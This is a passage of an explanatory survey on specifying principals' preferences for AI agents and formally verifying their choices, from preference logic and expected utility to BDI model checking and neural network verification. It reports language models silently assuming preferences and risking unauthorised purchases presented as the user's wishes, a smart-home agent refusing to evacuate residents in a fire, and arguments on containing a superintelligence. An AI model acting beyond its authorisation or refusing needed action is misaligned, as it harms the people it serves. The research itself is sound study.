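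Not having compared two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the principal were indifferent between the 6:00 and 9:00 trains, taking €5 off the 6:00 train would make them prefer it, so if they still can't choose, they were not indifferent. Sören Halldén, whose 1957 book is the usual starting point of preference logic, offered a theory for each of two readings of "equally good". In the first, two options are equally good if neither is better. In the second, they must also compare in the same way with everything else. The two trains fail this stricter test because the discounted 6:00 train is better than the full-price 6:00 train but not better than the 9:00 train.

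The distinction affects what the agent should do. If the principal is indifferent, the agent can simply toss a coin. If the principal hasn't compared the options, it may be better to ask, and the specification can require this:

> If some ticket on the menu is best, buy a best ticket. Otherwise, ask.

A principal who has ranked very little will get a lot of questions, and may prefer to let the agent buy any maximal ticket when the tickets are cheap. Either way, the agent has to recognise when the principal's preferences don't determine the choice.

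In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They wrote 3,360 prompts about randomly generated preferences and gave them to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are older than today's best models. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the preferences, and on those a model got credit only for indicating that it couldn't determine the answer.

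Some prompts gave a ranking of single items and asked about bundles. For example, a passenger might rank a window seat first, then a meal, then wifi, then lounge access. That ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer the window seat and the lounge or the meal and wifi. The models were right 85% to 100% of the time when the ranking determined the answer, depending on the model and the type of ranking. But they identified cases where it didn't at most 20% of the time. In those cases, they nearly always picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had more than 20.

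The models rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. Giving credit to answers that mentioned it raised accuracy by no more than 17 percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues also gave two of the models the problem rewritten as an everyday choice between meals, and both still almost never recognised that the ranking left the choice open.

Another task listed 150 pairwise comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items was preferred. If the comparisons settled the question, the model had to find a long chain linking the two items. This table shows how often each model answered correctly, with and without the explicit option "not enough information to decide":

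| Language model | Settled, no option | Unsettled, no option | Settled, with option | Unsettled, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Without the option, Claude always named a preferred item, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually gave up before finding the chain. So their high scores on unsettled questions don't show that they could tell the two kinds of question apart. Offering the option made Gemini perfect on this task but led Claude to decline many questions it had previously answered correctly.

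Letting the models write code removed the errors that came from long rankings. But they always answered the unsettled bundle questions incorrectly, because they wrote their assumption into the program. A proof that such a program works as designed would not prevent it from choosing between bundles that the principal had never compared.

It is fine for a friend ordering dinner to guess, as the models do, but Hosseini and colleagues warn that an agent could take actions its user never authorised while presenting them as the user's preferences. A ticket buyer doesn't have to rely on a language model to judge whether any ticket is best. Once the principal's preferences are written as a formal relation, a short program can check this by comparing each ticket with the others.

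### Choices under risk

Ticket A is cheap if the meeting goes ahead as planned and expensive if it moves. Decision theorists describe an option like this as a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and ask the principal to rank lotteries. If p and r are lotteries, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms that are usually stated as four conditions:

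- **Completeness:** for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- **Transitivity:** if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Continuity:** if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some mixture of them is worse than q.
- **Independence:** if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for every lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1. The same holds for indifference.

Their theorem is that a preference relation satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that:

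> p ≽ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q.

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The utility function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. The theorem helps with proofs because a principal can rank infinitely many lotteries by giving one number for each outcome.

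Suppose there is a 30% chance that the meeting will move once, in which case a principal with ticket A has to buy another for €100. Ticket A is then a lottery with a 70% chance of paying €100 and a 30% chance of paying €200. Ticket B costs €150 either way. Let the utility of paying €100 be 1 and that of paying €200 be 0. To find the utility of paying €150, the principal has to say what chance of paying €100 rather than €200 would be exactly as good. *VNM Theorem*, a page on the forum LessWrong, states continuity as the condition that such a probability exists. If the principal's answer is 60%, the utility of paying €150 is 0.6, and:

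> Expected utility of A = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
>
> Expected utility of B = 0.6

The agent should buy A. If the chance that the meeting moves rises above 40%, it should buy B. At 45%, A would still be cheaper on average, at €145, but this principal would pay €5 more to avoid the risk of paying €200.

A small error in an axiom can rule out almost all preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* states continuity, in both its text and its Lean code, for the case where p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r. This allows q to be p itself, and the axiom then requires some mixture of p and r to be better than p. But independence implies that p is better than any such mixture. Only someone who is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy the printed axioms, and any definition of an aligned AI system that builds on them has the same defect. Lean checks each step from the axioms to the theorem, but not whether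 any preferences other than complete indifference satisfy the axioms.

Even if the axioms are right, an agent can satisfy all four without having the principal's preferences. For example, an agent that multiplies every utility by −1 still satisfies them, but it will try to pay as much as possible for train tickets. The principal's 60% answer and the fact that they would rather pay €100 than €200 make u represent their preferences.

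Some principals reasonably reject the axioms themselves. The best-known objection comes from the economist Maurice Allais and concerns two choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 million for certain | 10% chance of €5 million, 89% chance of €1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of €1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of €5 million, otherwise nothing |

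Many people take the certain €1 million in choice 1 and the chance of €5 million in choice 2. No utility function allows both. If u(5), u(1) and u(0) are the utilities of €5 million, €1 million and nothing, the preference in choice 1 means that 0.11 u(1) is greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), while the preference in choice 2 means that 0.11 u(1) is less than the same sum.

If a principal has these preferences, an agent that provably maximises expected utility over these sums of money will go against them in at least one of the two choices. One could treat the preferences as a mistake that the agent should correct. But if the principal values certainty, or dreads ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million, the specification has to give up independence or describe the outcomes in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* covers the empirical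 failures of expected utility and some alternative models.

### What logics add

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but a principal may also want to state general preferences, obligations or the order in which things should happen. Logicians have built languages for each of these, but none of the languages can express everything.

Modal preference logic describes a set of possible worlds and a preference relation between them. The formula ◇≥φ is true in a world if φ is true in some world that is at least as good. Uφ is true if φ is true in every world. For the ticket buyer, one could write:

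> U(fixed → ◇≥ flexible)

In words, this formula means "for every world in which the agent buys a fixed ticket, there is a world at least as good in which it buys a flexible one". This is weaker than it sounds, because a single world in which a flexible ticket costs €10 in a sale might make it true, even if most flexible tickets are poor value. A stronger formula would require every flexible-ticket world to be at least as good as every fixed-ticket world, but one overpriced flexible ticket would make that false.

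People who say they prefer flexible tickets usually mean "other things being equal". Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy capture this by comparing only worlds that agree on a list of statements. Whoever writes the specification has to choose the list. If the list includes the price, the comparison never weighs flexibility against money.

Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, use the same kind of logic to define an agent's goals. Their formula μφ picks out the worlds in which φ is true and no strictly better world makes φ true, which is the idea of a maximal option again. "In the best worlds where the meeting is provisional, the principal has a flexible ticket" then becomes:

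> U(μ provisional → flexible)

In an endless series of better and better worlds, none would be best, so this formula would be true whatever ticket the agent bought. Souza and colleagues therefore rule out such series. Their logic also requires preferences to be transitive, so it can't represent the cycle between A, B and C. Entering the three comparisons as strict preferences produces a contradiction. Entering them as weak preferences turns the cycle into a three-way tie, which hides the problem.

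This logic can't express "the agent made sure that the principal had a flexible ticket", as opposed to a colleague having bought one. Logics of agency fill this gap with an operator [i]φ, which means "agent i sees to it that φ". Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, combine it with ⊗ᵢφ, which means "agent i ought to see to it that φ". In their example, Jade is cycling to work in London. She ought to keep left and could do so, but she sees to it that she doesn't. The corresponding sentence about a ticket buyer a is:

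> ⊗ₐ flexible ∧ ◇ flexible ∧ [a] ¬flexible

This means the agent ought to see to it that the principal has a flexible ticket, that this is possible, and that the agent instead sees to it that the principal doesn't have one. (◇ means "possibly".) An agent sees to something only if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's choice. The ticket buyer can see to it that the principal has a ticket, but not that the train is on time.

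In this logic, an agent ought to do only what it can do, so if flexible tickets have sold out, it has no duty to buy one. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm takes any formula in the language and returns either a proof or a counterexample. It can therefore check whether an action the agent is considering complies with its duties, or whether the agent can fulfil all its duties together. But the logic assumes that every agent always has at least one choice that meets its obligations, so it excludes the A-B-C cycle. It also describes only a single moment, so it can't express "ask before buying".

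Conditional preference networks are more practical when options have many features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible tickets and 523,776 pairs to compare. A network instead gives each feature a small table of preferences, which may depend on a few other features. If each depends on at most two others, 40 rows are enough. One row for the ticket buyer might be:

> If the meeting is provisional: flexible ≻ fixed, all else equal

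A network can't directly express "take a flexible ticket if it costs at most €60 more", because the two tickets differ in both flexibility and price. Some extensions allow a preference to hold regardless of another attribute, but an agent that preferred flexible tickets regardless of price would pay €1,000 for one.

Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, built such preferences into a language for programming agents. Their running example is an agent that chooses a restaurant and a meal. The stated preferences may not imply that either of two outcomes is better, so the agent looks for a maximal outcome, meaning one that no other provably beats. It doesn't need to check whether that outcome is the best.

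To express "ask before buying", the principal needs preferences over whole plans. Son and Pontelli, in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, provide a language for this with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until". In their travel example, a trip with three legs and ten ways to make each leg has 1,000 possible plans. A principal who wants the ticket buyer to ask first can write:

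> until(¬buy, ask)

Such formulas must be worded carefully. Son and Pontelli distinguish never calling a taxi from never having a taxi available at home. A plan in which a taxi turns up without being called satisfies only the first.

They also distinguish preferences from goals. A traveller who prefers to take a taxi to the airport should still drive if there are no taxis. If the taxi were part of the goal, the agent would find no acceptable plan and the traveller would miss the flight.

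## How is it proved that a decision program picks the preferred action?

A program can follow a ranking that has no cycles. Proving that it does is easiest when a programmer has written the agent's decisions as explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving an autonomous system's high-level decisions to a component written this way, so that engineers can verify them. A language model might still read the principal's emails and report whether a meeting is provisional, but a short program would decide which ticket to buy.

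### Agents written as beliefs, goals and plans

Many such programs are belief-desire-intention agents, or BDI agents, which borrow their vocabulary from Bratman's account of intention. A BDI agent's beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans of the form:

> trigger : guard ← body

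The trigger is an event, such as a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the body lists the steps to take if the guard is true. One of the ticket buyer's plans might be:

> get a ticket : believes that the meeting is provisional and a flexible ticket is on sale ← buy the flexible ticket

In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from its inputs, selects a plan that fits those beliefs and carries out a step of the plan.

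Program model checking runs the program's own code, whereas conventional model checking examines a separate model, which may leave out a fault in the code. Dennis and colleagues use Agent Java PathFinder, a tool that can save the state of a running agent, follow one course of events, then go back and follow another. If any run violates the specification, the tool returns that run as a counterexample. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which favours BDI agents partly for this reason, notes that the check takes place offline and so doesn't slow the agent down.

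### Checking a ticket buyer in all eight states

Suppose the ticket buyer's decisions depend on whether it believes each of three things:

- **u:** the meeting is provisional, so the trip is uncertain.
- **f:** a flexible ticket is on sale within the budget.
- **c:** a cheap fixed ticket is on sale.

A programmer writes three rules, which the agent tries in order:

1. If u and f, buy the flexible ticket.
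2. Otherwise, if c, buy the fixed ticket.
3. Otherwise, ask the principal.

The principal's order of preference is the same as before (flexible, ask, fixed if the trip is uncertain; fixed, flexible, ask if it is certain). Three yes-or-no beliefs give 2³ = 8 states:

| Beliefs held | What the agent does | What the principal prefers |
|---|---|---|
| u, f, c | buys flexible | buy flexible |
| u, f | buys flexible | buy flexible |
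| u, c | buys fixed (wrong) | ask |
| u | asks | ask |
| f, c | buys fixed | buy fixed |
| f | asks (wrong) | buy flexible |
| c | buys fixed | buy fixed |
| none | asks | ask |

The program fails in two states. When the trip is uncertain and only a fixed ticket is on sale, rule 2 makes the agent buy it without asking. When the trip is certain and only a flexible ticket is on sale, neither buying rule applies, so the agent asks a needless question.

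The programmer can fix the first fault by adding "and not u" to rule 2. An obvious fix for the second is to drop u from rule 1, so that the agent buys a flexible ticket whenever there is one. But this introduces a new fault. If the trip is certain and both tickets are on sale, the agent now buys the flexible one. Putting the rule about fixed tickets first solves the problem:

1. If c and not u, buy the fixed ticket.
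2. Otherwise, if f, buy the flexible ticket.
3. Otherwise, ask the principal.

Because a repair can break a state that used to work, the programmer has to recheck all eight:

| Beliefs held | Flexible-ticket rule first | Fixed-ticket rule first |
|---|---|---|
| u, f, c | buys flexible | buys flexible |
| u, f | buys flexible | buys flexible |
| u, c | asks | asks |
| u | asks | asks |
| f, c | buys flexible (wrong) | buys fixed |
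| f | buys flexible | buys flexible |
| c | buys fixed | buys fixed |
| none | asks | asks |

To give this task to a model checker, the programmer states the specification in temporal logic. Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B means "the agent believes" and A means "the agent takes the action":

> □(A fixed → (B c ∧ ¬B u))
>
> □(A flexible → (B f ∧ (B u ∨ ¬B c)))
>
> □(A ask → (¬B f ∧ (B u ∨ ¬B c)))
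>
> ◇(A fixed ∨ A flexible ∨ A ask)

The first three formulas allow each action only when the principal prefers no other available option to it. They need no preference operator, because the programmer has already turned the ranking into conditions on beliefs. The last formula rules out an agent that never acts. The formulas describe a single booking and assume that the agent's beliefs don't change between deciding and acting.

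### From a ticket buyer to a satellite

Dennis and colleagues apply the same idea to machines that move. They first separate the decision program from the control software. On their satellites, the control software works with numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, and an intermediate layer translates these into beliefs, such as "a thruster is broken". They can list every belief that might reach the decision program by reading this layer's code.

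Dennis and colleagues then disconnect the decision program from everything else and connect it to an artificial environment that supplies beliefs and messages at random. The model checker follows every random choice, so it covers every combination on the list, including any that make no physical sense. To limit the search, they assume that reasoning takes no time, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. Finally, they check a temporal property of the agent's beliefs and actions.

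Dennis and colleagues have to add assumptions to prove anything about the outside world. In one example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for someone buried in rubble. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. A logic prover derived from these premises that the robot will find the person. The derivation fails without the assumption that the person stays still, because a moving person might never be in the same square as the robot.

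The satellite program was a harder test, because its developers had not written it with verification in mind. The satellites had to take up positions in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster broke. These are some of the results, on a laptop with a dual-core processor:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite reaches its position if no thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite reaches its position despite repairable faults in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
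| One satellite reaches its position or detects a broken thruster, when any of three may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader gets four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never gives one satellite two positions at once | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The leader gets the satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each property is about what the satellite or the leader believes, and most also include the assumption that parts of the control software work or that the other satellites respond. The time a check takes depends on how much reasoning each state involves as well as on the number of states, which is why the check with 1,563 states was faster than the one with 1,381.

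The developers had already tested the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" inserted hardware faults, and on a physical test rig. Model checking still revealed cases that the program did not handle, such as a thruster that breaks again just after a successful repair. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe another bug, in which a satellite ordered to move elsewhere while recovering from a fault could try to go to two places at once.

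The method can also build on proofs about physics. Another team had proved that cars with adaptive cruise control will not collide if they accelerate freely only when they are a safe distance from the car in front, and gave a formula for that distance. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and obeys the driver, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. The agent therefore meets the condition in the first proof as long as the car calculates the distance correctly.

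### Proving that an agent takes the least bad plan

Sometimes every available plan does some harm, so the agent has to rank them. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote such an agent for an unmanned aircraft. It normally uses plans that comply with aviation's Rules of the Air. If none of these works, it requests alternatives from a planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. These concerns are ranked by seriousness. The agent compares plans by their most serious violations first and uses lesser ones to break ties.

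In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in three places:

| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns violated |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The agent chooses the road because the field with people involves a rank 5 violation, and the field with power lines ties with the road at rank 4 but also involves a rank 3 violation.

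The formal proof concerned a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and the usual right turn has failed. The agent can turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. The model checker explored every order in which these plans might succeed or fail. It proved four properties, which together mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

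These four properties are weaker than preference-consistency. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent can either return to base, which risks a collision with another aircraft, or make an emergency landing, which carries the same risk and violates two further concerns. An agent that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also violates the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the best plan.

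A proof that an agent follows its ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is right. In a third scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The paper ranks damage to the aircraft itself as least serious and a collision with a manned aircraft as most serious, so the agent turns left into the runway lights. But the paper's program listing reverses these ranks. An agent using the listing would follow its ranking perfectly and continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

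Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore recommend proving both that the program follows its ranking and that the ranking leads to the right action in particular scenarios. For the aircraft, they checked every combination of four landing sites and confirmed that it would land on a road only if no empty field was available.

A smart home failed a check of the second kind. Its agent followed the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. Turning them on counted as using a bad effect to achieve safety, so the agent refused to evacuate the house. Dennis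 and Fisher argue that many people would have approved these rules without noticing the problem.

### Good choices from imperfect beliefs

Even with the right ranking, these proofs establish only that the agent chooses well given its beliefs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that their agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs" (*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*).

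Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked the choices of a robot that tries to stop people from walking into a hole. For each possible action, the robot predicts whether a person or the robot itself would fall in or collide with something, and it puts people's safety ahead of its own. The check covered four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of these four bad outcomes, giving 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. In all of them, the robot chose an action that would leave a person in the hole only if every other action would too.

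In another test, the robot was on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards it. One person never fell in, but the other did with a probability of 72%. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, where the hole could block its path to the second person. Because it predicted the effects of only one action at a time, it could not foresee that this move would leave it unable to help.

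The ticket buyer similarly depends on its calendar. If the calendar marks a provisional meeting as confirmed, or the reverse, the repaired agent makes a worse choice in the four states where a fixed ticket is on sale, but its choice in the other four doesn't change. An agent that never updated its calendar would also pass the eight-state check, because the check itself supplies the agent's beliefs. Fisher and colleagues therefore call for a separate analysis of how accurate and reliable the system's beliefs are.

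They prove things about an agent's choices rather than the outcomes for two reasons. First, no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. Second, they want to judge agents partly as we judge people. They consider an agent "innocent" if it causes harm because its information was wrong, and find it more worrying if the agent knew of the danger and went ahead.

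Fisher and colleagues favor such proofs as a basis for certification, in which a regulator decides whether a machine is safe enough to use. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. When the pilot is a BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent, engineers can check that assumption. Fisher and colleagues translated three of the Rules of the Air into logic, including the rule that aircraft approaching head-on must turn right, and verified that their agent's decisions follow them.

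Explicit beliefs and rules also make mistakes easier to investigate. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a verified ethical layer for real robots and added a recorder that logs its reasoning, like an aircraft's black box. If the ticket buyer made a bad purchase, such a log would show whether the calendar was wrong or the agent had applied a bad rule, and therefore who was responsible. That is useful to a regulator or an insurer, but the principal has still lost €40 on a worthless ticket.

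### Searching every case or reasoning about the rules

Checking every combination of beliefs takes much longer as the number of beliefs grows. With n yes-or-no beliefs there are 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The largest satellite check covered about 3.5 states a second. At that rate, 20 beliefs would take about three and a half days and 30 would take nearly ten years. Today's computers are faster, but every ten extra beliefs multiply the number of combinations by about a thousand. Dennis and colleagues kept their searches manageable by restricting the inputs, for example by letting only one thruster fail, and they list these restrictions beside their results.

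Deduction can avoid the enumeration. To prove that the repaired ticket buyer is correct, we can take its rules one at a time:

- If it buys a fixed ticket, the trip is certain, and a fixed ticket is then the principal's first choice.
- If it buys a flexible ticket, either the trip is uncertain, which makes a flexible ticket the first choice, or the trip is certain and there is no fixed ticket.
- If it asks, there is no flexible ticket. Either the trip is uncertain, so the principal prefers a question to a fixed ticket, or there is nothing to buy.

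Suppose the agent also has 17 beliefs about seats and meals, which these rules ignore. Its beliefs now have over a million possible combinations, but the argument stays the same.

Theorem provers automate such arguments. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use one to work out which actions are permissible. Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, can express what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action is permissible if it meets these conditions:

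- It is not forbidden.
- Its total benefit minus its total harm exceeds a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They leave out the further condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires harder, counterfactual reasoning.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes how a prover can derive goals from obligations. If an agent believes φ, and believes that it ought to bring about ψ when φ is true, the prover infers that the agent has the goal ψ. For example, if the ticket buyer believes that the trip is uncertain and only a fixed ticket is on sale, and that it ought to ask in such cases, the prover derives the goal of asking.

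An ordinary prover can draw false conclusions from statements about beliefs, because it treats different names for the same thing as interchangeable. For example, if someone believes the 9:00 train is on time, and that train is the one with the broken heating, the prover might conclude that they believe "the train with the broken heating" is on time, even if they don't know about the heating. Govindarajulu and colleagues prevent this by temporarily replacing each statement about beliefs or obligations with a plain symbol before running an ordinary prover. If the prover finds no proof, their program applies the special rules for beliefs and obligations and tries again. They had not yet proved that this algorithm derives only valid conclusions, or that it finds every proof there is.

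In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose building such reasoning into a robot's operating system, so that no other software can bypass it. But they acknowledge Alonzo Church's result that no algorithm can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. A theorem prover may therefore run forever, whereas a search of a finite model always ends if the computer has enough time and memory.

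Some permissions depend on the absence of a proof. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal definition, an action must not be forbidden, and a prover would normally check this by trying to derive a prohibition. If the prover runs out of time before deriving one, a prohibition may still exist. If the programmers left out the rule that company money may not pay for family trips, the prover cannot derive that prohibition, however long it runs.

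Model checking can also establish which actions are permitted. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) build models from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions and search them automatically. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), they also consider settings with several agents and changing surroundings, and demonstrate the approach on an unmanned aircraft.

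Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that their conditions could also be used to check systems of any design, including neural networks, provided that the system shows the prover which effects it expects and which of them it intends. A BDI agent lists its intentions explicitly, but someone would have to find out what a neural network intends before the prover could check it.

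## What can be proved about a trained agent?

Proofs about a trained agent have less to build on than proofs about a BDI agent, because nobody writes down the trained agent's rules. A trained agent usually runs on a neural network, which turns numbers describing a situation into numbers that determine an action. Training adjusts the network's weights until the results are good enough.

### No checker works for every agent

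No checker can take the code of any agent and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the agent chooses as its principal prefers. If one existed, a programmer could write a ticket buyer that runs the checker on the ticket buyer's own code. The program would buy the wrong ticket if the verdict is that it always chooses well, and follow the correct rules if the verdict is that it doesn't. The checker would therefore be wrong about this agent whichever verdict it gave.

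Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use this construction. It goes back to Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to everything that programs compute:

> If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

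The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns no verdict. Such a checker could return no verdict on the mischievous ticket buyer, and the principal could delegate only to agents the checker had approved.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) are more pessimistic in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a program that runs another program and then harms people. The harm happens only if the other program stops, so a procedure that recognised every harmful program would also solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. They then assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment. At best, they expect an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

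*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, argues that engineers need to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

An agent can run arbitrary programs without letting them choose its actions. For example, a ticket-buying agent could run any code in a sandbox and still buy tickets only by its three verified rules. A checker can avoid approving bad agents by rejecting any agent for which it lacks a proof, though it will then reject some good agents too.

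Alfonseca and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that restrictions make an AI less useful. Formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, and they doubt that a machine restricted in this way could help with epidemics or climate change. CSER also concedes that complex programs may have consequences that are hard to predict in practice. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a question that no algorithm can settle for every system in a class may still be easy to settle for many of them.

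Melo and colleagues argue from Rice's theorem that developers should build agents from parts with proven properties rather than try to verify arbitrary agents afterwards. An ordinary neural network is a promising part because it performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. If its input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. The ticket buyer's input had three bits, so there were only eight to try. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits.

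An agent usually runs its network in a loop that may never end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, therefore proposes forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

Even if an agent always stops, it may be impossible to decide whether it will ever make a mistake. For example, a ticket buyer could receive a whole number n of any size, run another program for n steps, and buy the wrong ticket if that program has finished by then. This agent always stops, but it is free of mistakes only if the other program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. A fixed limit on the agent's total number of steps solves this problem because it limits how much the agent can read. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such limits only make it possible to decide whether an agent is aligned, so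 a check may still find that it isn't.

### Proofs about a range of inputs

Verifiers of neural networks avoid trying every input by calculating bounds on the outputs over a whole region of inputs. Suppose a tiny network chooses between a fixed and a flexible ticket. It receives u, the percentage chance that the meeting will move, and e, the extra cost of the flexible ticket in euros, and calculates:

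> h₁ = max(0, 2u − e)
>
> h₂ = max(0, u − 50)
>
> score = h₁ − h₂ − 35

The agent buys the flexible ticket if the score is positive. Both h₁ and h₂ replace negative numbers with zero, a common operation in neural networks called ReLU.

Suppose the principal prefers the flexible ticket whenever u is between 60 and 80 and e is between 40 and 60. To prove that the agent always buys it in these cases, a verifier has to show that the score stays positive. It can bound h₁ and h₂ separately and combine the results:

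| Chance that the meeting moves | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 60 to 120 | 10 to 30 | −5 to 75 |
| 60% to 70% | 60 to 100 | 10 to 20 | 5 to 55 |
| 70% to 80% | 80 to 120 | 20 to 30 | 15 to 65 |

The first row is inconclusive. A score of −5 would require h₁ to be 60, which happens only when u is 60, and h₂ to be 30, which happens only when u is 80. Splitting the region in two removes this impossible combination. The score is positive in both halves, which proves the claim for infinitely many combinations of u and e.

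If the principal also preferred flexible tickets that cost up to €80 extra, the claim would be false. At u = 60 and e = 80, the score is 40 − 10 − 35 = −5, so the agent buys the fixed ticket. A verifier can report this case as a counterexample.

The best-known early case concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

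In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Each ReLU unit either passes its total on or outputs zero, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, Reluplex solves the linear part of the problem first and considers a unit's two cases only when it has to, so it can often skip this step for most units. Some of the original checks still took days or never finished.

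Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu problems are still among them, now with a limit of about two minutes each. These are some of the networks:

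| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The scores meet a condition over a range of situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
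| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

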